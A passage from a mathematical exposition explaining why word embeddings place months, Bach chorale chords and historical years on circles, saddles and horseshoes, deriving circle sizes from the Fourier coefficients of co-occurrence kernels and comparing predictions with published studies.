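For $k=6$, the radius column gives the distance from zero along a single axis. The variance shares count each eigenvalue for $k=1$ to $5$ twice, because each belongs to two axes. The first plane therefore accounts for 2 × 1.953 = 3.906 of the total variance of 9.006, or 43%.

In the first plane, the months go around a circle once in calendar order, with January at (0.571, 0), February at (0.494, 0.285) and April at (0, 0.571). In the second plane they go around twice, so January and July share a position. In the third, January, May and September share a position.

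A plot of the first two principal components would show a perfect ring even though it leaves out 57% of the variance. The plot also makes neighbouring months look much closer than they are. In it, January is 0.30 from February and 1.14 from July, almost four times as far. In the full space, the distances are 1.00 and 1.39. Each month has its own direction in that space, and the two-dimensional plot shows only the part that varies slowly over the year.

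### The saddle

Published plots in three dimensions show the months on a bent loop that resembles the rim of a Pringle, a saddle-shaped crisp. Karkada and colleagues attribute the bend to the next wave after the first pair. Write $x$ and $y$ for the two coordinates in the first plane and $z$ for one coordinate from the second. In the example, with $\theta = 30°$ times the number of the month,

$$x = 0.571\cos\theta,\qquad y = 0.571\sin\theta,\qquad z = 0.408\cos 2\theta.$$

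Since $\cos 2\theta = \cos^2\theta - \sin^2\theta$, the height is $z = 1.25\,(x^2 - y^2)$, the equation of a saddle. January and July are the high points, at $z = 0.408$, and April and October are the low points, at $z = -0.408$. Between January and April, February is at $z = 0.204$ and March is at $z = -0.204$.

Which months are high has no particular meaning, because the second plane contains every mixture of $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, and using a different mixture moves the high points round the year. In real counts the two eigenvalues of a pair differ slightly, so the calculation settles on one mixture, but small irregularities can determine which one. The saddle shape depends on $k=2$ coming second. If $k=3$ came second, the rim would rise and fall three times a year.

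### What too few dimensions cut off

An embedding with few dimensions keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. Suppose the twelve months were the whole vocabulary. With three dimensions, the embedding would keep the constant wave and the first circle. With five, it would also keep the second circle. The inner products between months would then be:

| Distance in months | All dimensions | Five dimensions | Three dimensions |
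|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.742 | 0.576 |
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 | 0.532 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.329 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.091 | −0.076 |

The cut to three dimensions removes the kernel's sharp peak at short distances and leaves a smooth curve. A month's inner product with its neighbour is then 92% of its inner product with itself, compared with 50% in the full embedding. January is still easy to distinguish from July but hard to distinguish from February. The ring in the plot doesn't change, because the cut doesn't alter the waves it keeps.

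A cut between the two waves of a pair does more damage. With only two dimensions, the embedding keeps the constant wave and one wave from the first pair, say the cosine. All the months then lie on a line, and February coincides with December. Which months coincide is arbitrary, since any mixture of the cosine and sine could have been kept. Karkada and colleagues therefore assume that the cut doesn't split a pair when they calculate how well one can read a word's position from a limited number of components.

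In a real vocabulary, the cut applies to the whole table, not to the months block alone, so the example shows what kind of detail is lost but not at how many dimensions.

### The match with months in text8

The counts of months are only roughly circulant, so the embeddings could still differ from these circles. Storan and colleagues compared the predicted circles with the actual embeddings for text8, the small Wikipedia extract. They took the average entry of $M^*$ at each distance as the kernel, calculated the circles for $k=1$ and $k=2$ from it, and rotated each circle to best fit the corresponding pair of principal components. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual vectors of each month, which is 1 if the two point the same way. The average was 0.96. When they randomly shuffled the month labels, the average was 0.35, and 95% of the shuffles gave less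 than 0.53. The shuffled average is above zero because the procedure also rotates the wrong predictions to fit.

The first two eigenvalues, 2.17 and 1.59, belong to waves with $k=1$, and the next two, 0.88 and 0.76, to waves with $k=2$. Perfect symmetry would make the eigenvalues within each pair equal. To assign a frequency to each eigenvector, Storan and colleagues calculated how much of its squared length lies in the plane of each frequency. The shares for the assigned frequencies were 0.99, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.88, compared with about 0.17 for a random direction. The eigenvalues of the invented kernel above, 1.953 and 1, are reasonably close to those from this corpus.

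The angles fit the theory less evenly. The median step between consecutive months was 31° in the first plane, compared with a predicted 30°, and 66° in the second, compared with a predicted 60°. The steps of a path that closes after two turns average exactly 60°, so a median of 66° means some steps are much shorter.

Part of the agreement depends on filtering out "may" as a verb. The word occurs 19,115 times in text8, about six times as often as any other month. Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence only if a number came just before it, two numbers followed it, or another month was next to it. That left 3,129 occurrences and raised the average cosine from 0.90 to 0.96.

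The prediction uses the averages of the same table whose individual entries give the embeddings. The embeddings come from factorizing the centred table for the twelve months directly, without any training. A cosine of 0.96 therefore shows that the departures from symmetry in text8 are too small to spoil the first two circles. It isn't independent evidence that trained embeddings factorize $M^*$. The best support for that is the earlier comparison with word2vec.

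### Which frequency leads

Translation symmetry by itself guarantees that the coordinates are sinusoids and that, in each plane, all words are equally far from the centre and consecutive words are separated by equal angles. But the eigenvalues depend on the kernel, and they determine the radii and which plane appears in a plot of the first two components.

Symmetry doesn't determine the order of the words. If we list the months in steps of five (January, June, November, April, September, February, July, December, May, October, March, August), the table is still circulant, because its entries still depend only on the number of places between two months in the list. A wave of frequency 5 in calendar order has frequency 1 in this order. In the example, the plane for $k=5$ contains an evenly spaced ring of all twelve months in this order. We don't see this ring because its eigenvalue is 0.354,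 compared with 1.953 for the calendar ring.

The calendar ring comes first whenever the kernel falls with cyclic distance, whatever its exact shape. We can show this by building the kernel out of arc tables. An arc table has a 1 for every pair of words at most $r$ steps apart and a 0 for every other pair. A kernel that never rises with distance is a constant plus a sum of arc tables, each multiplied by the drop in the kernel just beyond that arc. For the seasons, the kernel 1.5, 1.0, 0.2 is a constant 0.2, plus 0.5 times the arc that contains only the word itself, plus 0.8 times the arc that reaches one step each way. All these tables have the same waves as eigenvectors, so their eigenvalues add, and the constant contributes only at $k=0$. It is therefore enough to show that $k=1$ leads for each arc separately.

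An arc that reaches $r$ steps each way covers $n = 2r+1$ words, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the wave's cosines over those words, centred on a crest:

$$\sum_{d=-r}^{r}\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{N} = \frac{\sin(n\pi k/N)}{\sin(\pi k/N)}.$$

The slowest wave stays near its crest for longest, while faster waves rise and fall within the arc and partly cancel out. For a proof, let $y = \pi k/N$, which runs from $\pi/N$ at $k=1$ up to $\pi/2$. Replacing $n$ by $N-n$ changes at most the sign of the ratio $\sin(ny)/\sin y$, so assume $n \le N/2$. The ratio falls steadily as $y$ goes from 0 to $\pi/(2n)$, a range that includes $\pi/N$. Beyond $\pi/(2n)$, the numerator is at most 1 in size and the denominator is larger than $\sin(\pi/(2n))$, so the ratio stays smaller in size than it was at $\pi/(2n)$. It is therefore largest in size at $k=1$.

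The argument also covers negative eigenvalues, since it compares absolute values. Ties are still possible in special cases, such as when a word has a large entry with itself and equal entries with all the others. On a cycle of five or more words, a drop in the entries from distance 1 to distance 2 is enough to rule out ties.

The same fact is used in seriation, the task of recovering the hidden order of items from a table of their similarities whose rows and columns have been shuffled. *Reconstructing Latent Orderings by Spectral Clustering* (2018) proves that, for a class of circulant similarity tables, two leading eigenvectors place the items on a circle, equally spaced and in their true cyclic order. It also notes that the eigenvector pairs for higher frequencies go round the circle several times and so lose the order.

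Even if the kernel falls with distance, the eigenvalues of the higher frequencies need not fall in order. Suppose the matrix entry is 1 for months up to three steps apart and 0 for months farther apart. The eigenvalue is 3.73 for $k=1$ and −1 for $k=2$, and the next largest positive eigenvalue after 3.73 is 1, for $k=4$. In an embedding with one vector per word, the second plane would then have three clusters of four months each, and there would be no saddle. In the worked example, each frequency has a smaller eigenvalue than the one before because the kernel is exponential.

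### Chords a fifth apart

The major chords in Bach's chorales lie on a circle, but not in the obvious order. Western music divides the octave into twelve semitones, after which the note names repeat, so the twelve major chords form a cycle just as the months do: C, C sharp, D and so on. Transposition symmetry makes their co-occurrence table circulant. If neighbours in this order occurred together most often, adjacent chords would be 30° apart on the leading ring.

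In the 371 chorales that Storan and colleagues analysed, each semitone is a turn of 150° in the leading plane, which corresponds to a frequency of 5. C sharp is therefore almost opposite C. The major chords nearest to C are F and G, 30° away on either side. G is seven semitones above C, and 7 × 150° is 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. Musicians call seven semitones a fifth, and the ring is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. All twelve chords have separate positions because 5 and 12 have no common factor.

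This is consistent with the argument about arcs, which concerns a kernel that falls with distance along some cycle. Here that cycle is the circle of fifths. Chords a fifth apart often follow each other in this kind of music, while chords a semitone apart occur in the same passage much less often. Relisting the chords by fifths turns frequency 5 into frequency 1, just as relisting the months by fives would. The circular order in a plot of embeddings therefore reflects which words tend to occur together, and it can differ from the order in which people recite them.

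The minor chords complicate the picture. Storan and colleagues converted the chorales into 24,374 chords, of which 78% were major or minor triads, and counted pairs within three chords of each other. The full table has 24 rows. Transposition symmetry alone would give the major and the minor chords a ring each, possibly of different sizes. Inversion swaps major with minor and reverses the direction of the steps. If the table stays the same under this swap, neither ring can be larger than the other. With $m$ for the number of semitones above C, the predicted positions in the leading plane are

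$$\text{major: } r\,\big(\cos(150°m + \varphi),\ \sin(150°m + \varphi)\big)\qquad \text{minor: } r\,\big(\cos(150°m - \varphi),\ \sin(150°m - \varphi)\big).$$

These are two interleaved rings of equal radius $r$, rotated relative to each other by $2\varphi$. The counts, not the symmetry, determine $r$ and $\varphi$. A stricter pattern that places the minor chords exactly halfway between the major ones had an $R^2$ of only 0.699, compared with 0.822 for transposition and inversion together.

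The formula comes from a general theorem in the same paper. Transpositions and inversions form a group, meaning a set of moves that one can combine and undo, but unlike calendar shifts, their result depends on their order. Waves alone can't give the coordinates for such a group. Storan and colleagues prove that the coordinates are instead entries of small matrices that represent the moves, and that these entries reduce to sines and cosines when the moves are shifts along a cycle.

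For the leading plane, the average cosine between predicted and actual chord positions is 0.98, compared with 0.40 when the chord labels are shuffled. The agreement is lower in the weaker planes, at 0.94 in the second, which has a step of 60°, and 0.80 in the third, which has a step of 90°. When Storan and colleagues counted pairs over wider or narrower windows, the steps stayed largely the same, with some drift in the third plane, while the eigenvalues changed noticeably more. We would expect this if the symmetry determines the steps and the details of the counts determine the eigenvalues.

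As with the months, the prediction and the embedding for the chords come from the same counts, but the chords were also tested on separate data. Storan and colleagues split the chorales into two halves, averaged the table for one half according to the symmetry, and used it to predict the embeddings from the other half. When the table was built from the full half, the unaveraged version predicted slightly better. With only 12 chorales, the symmetric table reached a cosine of 0.892, the best of the eight patterns they compared, and matching it with the unaveraged table took about 50 chorales. If the symmetry weren't there, averaging would have mixed unlike pairs and should have made the predictions from small samples worse.

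Storan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the circle of fifths outside Bach, in chord embeddings from about 89,000 popular songs. They also found the two rings in ChordBERT, a small neural network for chord sequences, with an average cosine of 0.91. That figure is weaker evidence for the role of co-occurrence counts, because they calculated the prediction from the network's own internal states and chose the layer whose first two components already had the right frequency.

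## How the fall-off of co-occurrence sets the size of each circle

Two corpora can have the same translation symmetry and still give embeddings of different shapes. The symmetry fixes the waves, and the embedding otherwise depends on the corpus only through the kernel $C(d)$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the kernel's Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$, which measures how much of a wave with $k$ crests the kernel contains. The circle with frequency $k$ has radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/N}$, so its squared radius is proportional to this coefficient.

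The $N$ eigenvalues add up to $N\,C(0)$, so the squared radii and the squares of the two unpaired coordinates add up to $C(0)$, a word's inner product with itself. In the earlier example, where each extra month halves the contribution, $C(0)$ is 1.00. The constant wave accounts for 0.25 of this, the first circle for 0.33, the second for 0.17, and all the faster waves together for 0.26. If $C(0)$ stays the same, the first circle can be larger only if another circle or an unpaired coordinate is smaller.

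### The exponential kernel

For the periodized exponential, which fits the month counts well, the sum that gives $\lambda_k$ has a closed form. The kernel adds up contributions from every lap of the cycle, and a wave with a whole number of turns has the same values on every lap. We can therefore replace the sum over $N$ positions and all laps by a single sum over all whole numbers $r$. With $q$ for the factor by which the exponential falls at each step and $\theta = 2\pi k/N$ for the angle of the wave at each step, this is a geometric series:

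$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2\sum_{r=1}^{\infty} q^r\cos(r\theta) = \frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos\theta+q^2}.$$

For $q = 1/2$ and $k = 2$, the cosine is ½ and the result is 0.75/0.75 = 1, which matches the eigenvalue we got by summing the terms. The denominator grows with $k$ up to $N/2$, so each circle is smaller than the one before.

Karkada and colleagues state this result as Corollary 2 and simplify it for a cycle with many words. They give the whole cycle a length of 2, so their decay length $\sigma$ is in half-cycles, and $\sigma = 1$ means six months. Then $q = e^{-2/(\sigma N)}$. As $N$ grows, the numerator $1-q^2$ approaches $4/(\sigma N)$. The denominator is $(1-q)^2 + 2q(1-\cos\theta)$, which approaches $4/(\sigma^2N^2) + 4\pi^2k^2/N^2$. Dividing gives

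$$\frac{\lambda_k}{N} \;\to\; \frac{\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2k^2}.$$

For $\sigma = 1$, the denominators for the first two circles are $1+\pi^2 \approx 10.9$ and $1+4\pi^2 \approx 40.5$. The first eigenvalue is 3.72 times the second, so the first circle has 1.93 times the radius of the second. The exact formula for twelve words gives a ratio of 1.86.

The limit also shows how the decay length affects the sizes of the circles. When $\pi\sigma k$ is well below 1, the 1 in the denominator dominates and the circles are about equally large. When $\pi\sigma k$ is well above 1, the eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$ and the radii as $1/k$. With an exponential kernel, the first circle is therefore at most twice as large as the second, however slowly the counts fall off. In text8, the four leading eigenvalues that Storan and colleagues measured for the months average 1.88 for the first circle and 0.82 for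 the second, so the ratio of the radii is about 1.5.

Only such ratios can safely be compared between papers, because the prefactors differ. Proposition 1 of Karkada and colleagues uses the plain sum for $\lambda_k$, as here, but the precise statement of Corollary 2 multiplies the sum by an extra factor of $2/N$. Storan and colleagues write the radius as $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, without the factor of $2/N$. For the example with $q = 1/2$, the first two radii are 0.571 and 0.408 by Proposition 1, 0.233 and 0.167 by Corollary 2, and 1.398 and 1 by the formula of Storan and colleagues. The ratio is 1.40 in all three cases.

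### Smoother, narrower and flatter kernels

An exponential has a sharp corner at distance zero, and it takes fast waves to build a corner. This is why its coefficients fall only as $1/k^2$. A Gaussian kernel, the bell curve, is rounded at the top and needs hardly any fast waves. With a standard deviation of $\tau$ half-cycles, and contributions from every lap added up as before, its coefficients are proportional to

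$$e^{-\pi^2\tau^2k^2/2}.$$

The exponent contains $k^2$, so each circle is smaller than the one before it, by a factor that grows with $k$. The table compares three invented kernels for the twelve months, with radii given relative to the first circle.

| Kernel | 2nd circle | 3rd circle | 4th circle | Variance in first plane | January–July distance ÷ January–February distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
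| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 months | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 83% | 2.9 |
| Exponential, decay length 6 months | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 61% | 1.8 |
| Exponential, decay length half a month | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 23% | 1.1 |

With the Gaussian, the first two circles contain 99% of the variance, so the months lie nearly in four dimensions. They form a smooth, gently bent loop, with neighbouring months close together. With the slow exponential, the loop in the first plane looks the same, but the months also differ in many smaller coordinates that a plot of that plane doesn't show.

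A narrow kernel makes all the circles nearly equal in size. Each month is then almost as far from its neighbour as from the month half a year away. In the extreme case, where $C(d)$ is zero except at $d = 0$, all the eigenvalues are equal and every pair of months is equally far apart. No plane has more variance than any other, so principal component analysis does not single out the one with the calendar ring.

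If the kernel is instead completely flat, with $C(d)$ the same at every distance including zero, only the constant wave has a nonzero eigenvalue. All twelve months then share a single point, and centering moves that point to the origin. A nearly flat kernel leaves a small ring. For an exponential with a decay length of 60 months, the ring has a radius of 0.14 and its centre is 3.16 from the origin. Centering removes this shared offset, so the plot can still show the ring even though it is tiny compared with the length of the uncentered vectors.

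### When a kernel can be a table of inner products

The radius formula contains a square root, so the radius is real only if $\lambda_k$ is non-negative. Herglotz and Bochner proved that a stationary kernel, one that depends only on the separation of two points, is positive semi-definite exactly when all its Fourier coefficients are non-negative. A kernel $M$ is positive semi-definite if $\sum_{ij} v_i M_{ij} v_j \ge 0$ for any list of numbers $v$. Herglotz proved the theorem for kernels on the integers and Bochner for continuous kernels on the line.

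We can prove this on a cycle by writing any list $v$ as a mixture of the $N$ waves. Because the waves are at right angles to each other, the sum equals $\sum_k \lambda_k|\hat v_k|^2$, where $\hat v_k$ is the amount of wave $k$ in $v$. If every $\lambda_k$ is non-negative, so is the sum. If some $\lambda_k$ is negative, the sum is negative when $v$ is wave $k$.

The condition matters for embeddings because if $M_{ij}$ is the inner product of the vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$, the same sum $\sum_{ij} v_iM_{ij}v_j$ is the squared length of $\sum_i v_iw_i$, which can't be negative for real vectors. No four real vectors have the inner products in the table for the four seasons. Its alternating wave has an eigenvalue of −0.3, so the vector "winter minus spring plus summer minus autumn" would need a squared length of 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2.

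The exponential passes the test because the numerator and denominator of its coefficients are both positive. The Gaussian also passes. Pólya observed this for the line and Schoenberg proved it for Euclidean spaces of any dimension, as *Sharp nonzero lower bounds for the Schur product theorem* (2019) recounts. *Strictly and non-strictly positive definite functions on spheres* (2011) gives the corresponding condition for continuous kernels on circles and spheres. If the kernel is 1 at distance zero, its coefficients must be non-negative and add up to 1.

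A kernel can fall steadily with distance and still have a negative Fourier coefficient. For example, if we apply a Gaussian with a standard deviation of two months directly to the cyclic distance, without adding the other laps, the kernel falls at every step from 0 to 6 months, but its coefficient at $k = 4$ is −0.008. Adding the other laps makes every coefficient positive, because the kernel's coefficients are then samples of the Gaussian's coefficients, which are all positive, at the frequencies that fit the cycle.

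### The objection from negative eigenvalues

Karkada and colleagues assume in their main argument that $M^*$ is positive semi-definite, but in their data it has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. It therefore cannot be a table of inner products, so a theory based on such tables might not apply to it.

Even a simple seasonal pattern can produce negative eigenvalues. Suppose the ratio of actual to expected pairs follows a single wave over the year, $1 + 0.8\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between two words on the cycle. The formula for $M^*$ turns the ratio's maximum of 1.8 into 0.57 and its minimum of 0.2 into −1.33, so the trough becomes much deeper than the crest is high. Describing this lopsided curve takes a second wave with a negative coefficient, −0.19 compared with 0.91 for the first. Karkada and colleagues note that the logarithm in PMI can also produce negative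 eigenvalues if the words are seasonal enough.

They answer the objection by working out what training does with the negative part. They split the table into a positive and a negative part, $M^* = M^+ - M^-$, where $M^-$ has the negative eigenvalues with their signs reversed, so both parts are positive semi-definite. With one vector per word, the inner products can match at most $M^+$. If each word also has a context vector for its role as a neighbour, as in word2vec, the inner products of word and context vectors can reproduce all of $M^*$.

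A vocabulary of two words shows how this works. Take "Los" and "Angeles", and suppose their invented entries in $M^*$ are 0.2 for each word with itself and 1 for the pair. The eigenvalues are 1.2 and −0.8. With one vector per word, only the first survives, and both words end up at the same point. With two vectors per word, a solution is:

| | Word vector | Context vector |
|---|---|---|
| Los | (0.775, 0.632) | (0.775, −0.632) |
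| Angeles | (0.775, −0.632) | (0.775, 0.632) |

The word vector of "Los" has an inner product of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 with the context vector of "Angeles" and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with its own context vector, as required. The minus sign is only in the context vectors. A plot of embeddings shows only the word vectors, whose inner products are 1 for each word with itself and 0.2 for the pair. The matrix of these inner products is $M^+ + M^-$, the matrix absolute value $|M^*|$, which has the same eigenvectors as $M^*$ and the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

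Other solutions fit equally well. Doubling all the word vectors and halving all the context vectors leaves their products unchanged, as does stretching the word vectors in a single direction and shrinking the context vectors to match. Karkada and colleagues single out one solution by assuming that the context vectors start out as a rotated copy of the word vectors. Gradual training then keeps the two sets equally large in every direction, so each is scaled by the square root of $|\lambda|$. Without such an assumption, the theory determines the word vectors only up to a linear transformation, which could turn a circle into an ellipse.

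### Why the whole vocabulary comes in

$|M^*|$ is the square root of the product of the table $M^*$ with itself. Each entry of that product is a sum over every word in the vocabulary, so finding the entry of $|M^*|$ for January and February requires the co-occurrence counts of all 25,000 words. The months' block of $|M^*|$ is therefore different from the absolute value of the months' block of $M^*$. In the example, the block of $M^*$ for "Los" alone is 0.2, whose absolute value is 0.2, but the entry for "Los" in $|M^*|$ is 1 because of "Angeles".

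Karkada and colleagues therefore replace their original assumption with a weaker one, that the months' blocks of $M^+$ and $M^-$ each have translation symmetry, with separate kernels. The plots of month counts for both parts support this. Both blocks are positive semi-definite because $M^+$ and $M^-$ are. Their Fourier coefficients are $\lambda_k^+$ and $\lambda_k^-$. The raw counts for the months give the difference $\lambda_k^+ - \lambda_k^-$, but the circles in the embedding depend on the sum $\lambda_k^+ + \lambda_k^-$, which is never negative.

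They still use the kernel of $M^*$ for their predictions, which requires only the counts for the words in question, so they typically miss the absolute size of the circles. They report that the frequencies and relative sizes nevertheless appear correct. The symmetry guarantees the frequencies, but nothing in the mathematics guarantees the relative sizes. Suppose $\lambda^+$ is 3 for the first circle and 1 for the second. If $\lambda^-$ is a third of $\lambda^+$ for both circles, the differences and the sums are both in the ratio 3 to 1. If $\lambda^-$ is 1 for both, the sums are 4 and 2, but the raw counts give the differences, 2 and 0, and so predict no second circle. The agreement on relative sizes is therefore an empirical finding about Wikipedia, and it could fail for another set of words.

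### A misfit on the diagonal

The exponential curve fits the month counts poorly at distance zero, which shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount. The circles therefore stay in the same order by size, but the ratios of their radii can change considerably.

For an exponential with a decay length of six months, the first two eigenvalues are 1.13 and 0.33. If the true diagonal is 0.3 higher than the curve, they become 1.43 and 0.63, and the ratio of the radii falls from 1.86 to about 1.5, which is the ratio in text8. An exponential that has a decay length of just under two months and fits the diagonal exactly gives the same ratio, so one can't infer the decay length from the first two circles without knowing how well the curve fits the diagonal.

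If the true diagonal is 0.1 below the curve, the ratio rises to 2.1, above the limit of 2 for a pure exponential. The smallest eigenvalue, which belongs to the alternating wave, falls from 0.08 to −0.02, so even a small shortfall on the diagonal can violate the Herglotz–Bochner condition.

### A year of 365 dates

Twelve points show the first circle clearly but are too few to show the shapes that faster waves produce. Karkada and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for calendar dates. They merged phrases such as "January 1" into single words before counting, which gave 365 words spaced one day apart on the same cycle. Consecutive dates are about 1° apart in the first plane, 2° in the second and 3° in the third. With this many words, the simple limit for the exponential kernel is also almost exact.

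Plotting one principal component against another then gives a Lissajous curve, the curve that a point draws when its two coordinates oscillate sinusoidally, usually at different frequencies:

$$x = A\sin(at), \qquad y = B\sin(bt+\delta).$$

The amplitudes $A$ and $B$ set the width and height of the curve, the frequencies $a$ and $b$ set how often it swings in each direction, and $\delta$ shifts one oscillation relative to the other. The first two components of the dates have the same frequency and amplitude and are a quarter of a cycle apart, so they trace a circle. Plotting a component from the first plane against one from the second gives frequencies 1 and 2. With coordinates $\sin\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, the dates trace a figure of eight, with 1 January and early July both at the crossing. With $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, they run along a parabola and back, so dates the same number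 of days before and after 1 January coincide.

Karkada and colleagues found Lissajous curves in the date embeddings and report that Corollary 2 predicts their amplitudes, phases and frequencies. The amplitudes test the theory most strictly, because a single decay length has to account for the relative sizes of all the circles. The phases are less informative because the sine and cosine of one frequency form a degenerate pair, so the theory can't predict whether a plot will show the figure of eight or the parabola. Karkada and colleagues judged the match by comparing plots, without a numerical score like the one Storan and colleagues calculated for the months.

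## Sequences with ends, maps and spheres

Historical years can have the same translation symmetry as months, but their sequence has ends, so the table for years is a Toeplitz matrix instead of a circulant one. The proof for months relied on getting the same twelve words back after a shift. If we take the 1950s, 1960s, 1970s and 1980s and shift each by one decade, we lose the 1950s and gain the 1990s, which are not in the original set.

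The wave 1, 0, −1, 0 was an eigenvector of the table for the four seasons, with eigenvalue 1.3. It is not an eigenvector of the table for these four decades, which has kernel values 1.5, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.3. Multiplying the decades' table by the wave gives 1.3, 0, −1.3 and −1.3, but the last entry would have to be 0 for the wave to be an eigenvector.

Reversing the order of the decades still leaves the table unchanged, so each eigenvector either reads the same in both directions or changes sign when reversed. The eigenvalues are 3.21, 2.18, 0.49 and 0.12, all different, whereas the seasons had 1.3 twice. On a cycle, shifting a cosine by a quarter of a wave turns it into a sine, and the two share an eigenvalue because the shift doesn't change the table. A line has no such shift, so no two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue.

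After centering, the first two components place the 1950s at (−0.94, −0.40), the 1960s at (−0.45, 0.40), the 1970s at (0.45, 0.40) and the 1980s at (0.94, −0.40). The decades lie in order along an arch, with a gap between the first and the last.

### Sinusoids without a cycle

If the kernel is exponential, the eigenvectors are still sinusoids, but they no longer complete a whole number of waves (Karkada and colleagues, Proposition 3). We can see why from a table with entries $q^{|i-j|}$. Suppose we multiply one word's row by $1+q^2$ and subtract $q$ times the row on either side. For $q = 1/2$, this is 1.25 times the row minus half of each neighbouring row. At the word itself the result is 1.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.75. One step away it is 0.625 − 0.5 − 0.125 = 0, and it is 0 everywhere else too. Combining three neighbouring rows in this way therefore inverts the table, up to a factor of 0.75.

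Applied to an eigenvector $v$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, this combination gives

$$(1-q^2)\,v_j = \lambda\left[(1+q^2)\,v_j - q\,(v_{j-1}+v_{j+1})\right].$$

The two neighbours of any entry thus sum to a fixed multiple of that entry. A sinusoid whose phase advances by $\theta$ at each step has this property, with the multiple $2\cos\theta$. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the same formula as for the periodized exponential on a cycle, but the possible angles are different.

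The first and last words, which have only one neighbour each, determine the angles. At the first word, subtracting $q$ times the second row from the first is enough to undo the table. This agrees with the rule for the other words only if the wave shrinks by the factor $q$ when continued one step beyond the end. Growing exponentials also satisfy that rule, but they can't meet this condition because they get larger towards the ends.

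Karkada and colleagues prove the result in the limit of many words, with positions $x$ running from −1 to 1 and a decay length $\sigma$ measured in half-spans. The combination of three rows then becomes a second-order differential operator:

$$\left(1-\sigma^2\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\right)e^{-|x|/\sigma} = 2\sigma\,\delta(x),$$

where $\delta(x)$ is an infinitely narrow spike at zero. In this limit, the condition at the right-hand end is that the slope equals $-1/\sigma$ times the height, with the opposite sign on the left.

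Write $\kappa$ for the wavenumber, the angle in radians through which the wave turns per unit of $x$. For the antisymmetric waves, $\sin\kappa x$, the end condition becomes $\tan\kappa = -\sigma\kappa$. These waves average to zero, so centering doesn't affect them. The symmetric waves have an average, and centering subtracts it. This also changes their end condition, to $\tan\kappa = \kappa/(1+\sigma(1+\sigma)\kappa^2)$. Numbering all the waves from slow to fast, the possible wavenumbers are

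$$\kappa_n = \begin{cases}\dfrac{(n+1)\pi}{2}-\arctan(\sigma\kappa_n) & n \text{ odd},\\[2ex] \dfrac{n\pi}{2}+\arctan\dfrac{\kappa_n}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)\kappa_n^2} & n \text{ even}.\end{cases}$$

The unknown is on both sides of the equation, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. For $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 1$, a first guess of 2 gives π − arctan 2 = 2.034, and substituting that gives 2.028. The solution is about 2.03.

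| Component | Wavenumber | Waves along the sequence | Eigenvalue $2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2\kappa^2)$ | Share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 0.65 | 0.391 | 45% |
| 2 | 3.29 | 1.05 | 0.170 | 20% |
| 3 | 4.91 | 1.56 | 0.080 | 9% |
| 4 | 6.36 | 2.02 | 0.048 | 6% |

Each component has its own frequency and size, unlike on a cycle. Without centering, the slowest symmetric waves would have wavenumbers of 0.86 and 3.43. Centering mostly removes the first, which is nearly flat, and leaves a single symmetric wave with a wavenumber of 3.29.

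### A horseshoe of years

Suppose the sequence is the years 1700 to 2020, so that $\sigma = 1$ means an invented decay length of 160 years. If we scale the coordinates so that their inner products match the centred kernel, five of the years have these positions:

| Year | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | −0.51 | −0.38 | 0.27 |
| 1780 | −0.49 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
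| 1860 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1940 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| 2020 | 0.51 | −0.38 | −0.27 |

In the first two components, the years form a horseshoe with its opening at the bottom. The ends curl inward a little because the first wave reaches its crest before the sequence ends. The curve is farthest right at 1984, with a value of 0.57, and turns back from there to 2020. The third component swings from one side to the other and back as the years pass. Earlier researchers found such swings in language models' representations of years and number lines, and called them ripples. In this theory, both the ripples and the bend in the ring of months are the faster waves.

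The horseshoe makes distant years look closer together than their dates suggest. In the plane of the first two components, 1700 is 0.95 from 1860 and 1.03 from 2020, although the second gap is twice as long in years. In the full embedding, the distances are 1.12 and 1.31. The kernel is already small after 160 years, so it can't fall much over the next 160, and the embedding can't put 2020 much farther from 1700 than it puts 1860. The horseshoe therefore doesn't mean that texts associate 1700 with 2020.

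Statisticians knew about horseshoe shapes before anyone looked for them in language models. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses the 2005 roll-call votes of the United States House of Representatives. Maps of the legislators, based on how similarly they voted, formed a horseshoe. The textbook explanation for such shapes was that only short distances in the data were accurate. The paper shows that an exponential kernel also produces horseshoes, because it gives less weight to large distances.

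Karkada and colleagues tested Proposition 3 on the years 1700 to 2020. They estimated the decay length from the Wikipedia counts and used it to calculate the predicted curve. They then compared this curve with the word embeddings and with the internal states of the language model Gemma 2 2B for prompts of the form "In the year 1776". All three are open curves with similar bends. The individual components of the word embeddings also follow the predicted waves, apart from kinks at the world wars. Choosing other start and end years doesn't change the general shape.

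The comparison is visual, with no score for the fit. The language model, Gemma 2 2B, also has a pattern that the theory doesn't predict. It reads a number digit by digit, so its states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other. This similarity appears as bright diagonals away from the main one in the table of inner products.

### Other kernels on long sequences

The cancellation between neighbouring rows is special to the exponential. For other kernels, we can still describe the middle of a long sequence. Suppose the kernel is zero beyond $r$ steps. For every word more than $r$ steps from both ends, an eigenvector then has to satisfy the same equation as on a cycle:

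$$\sum_{d=-r}^{r} C(d)\,v_{j+d} = \lambda v_j.$$

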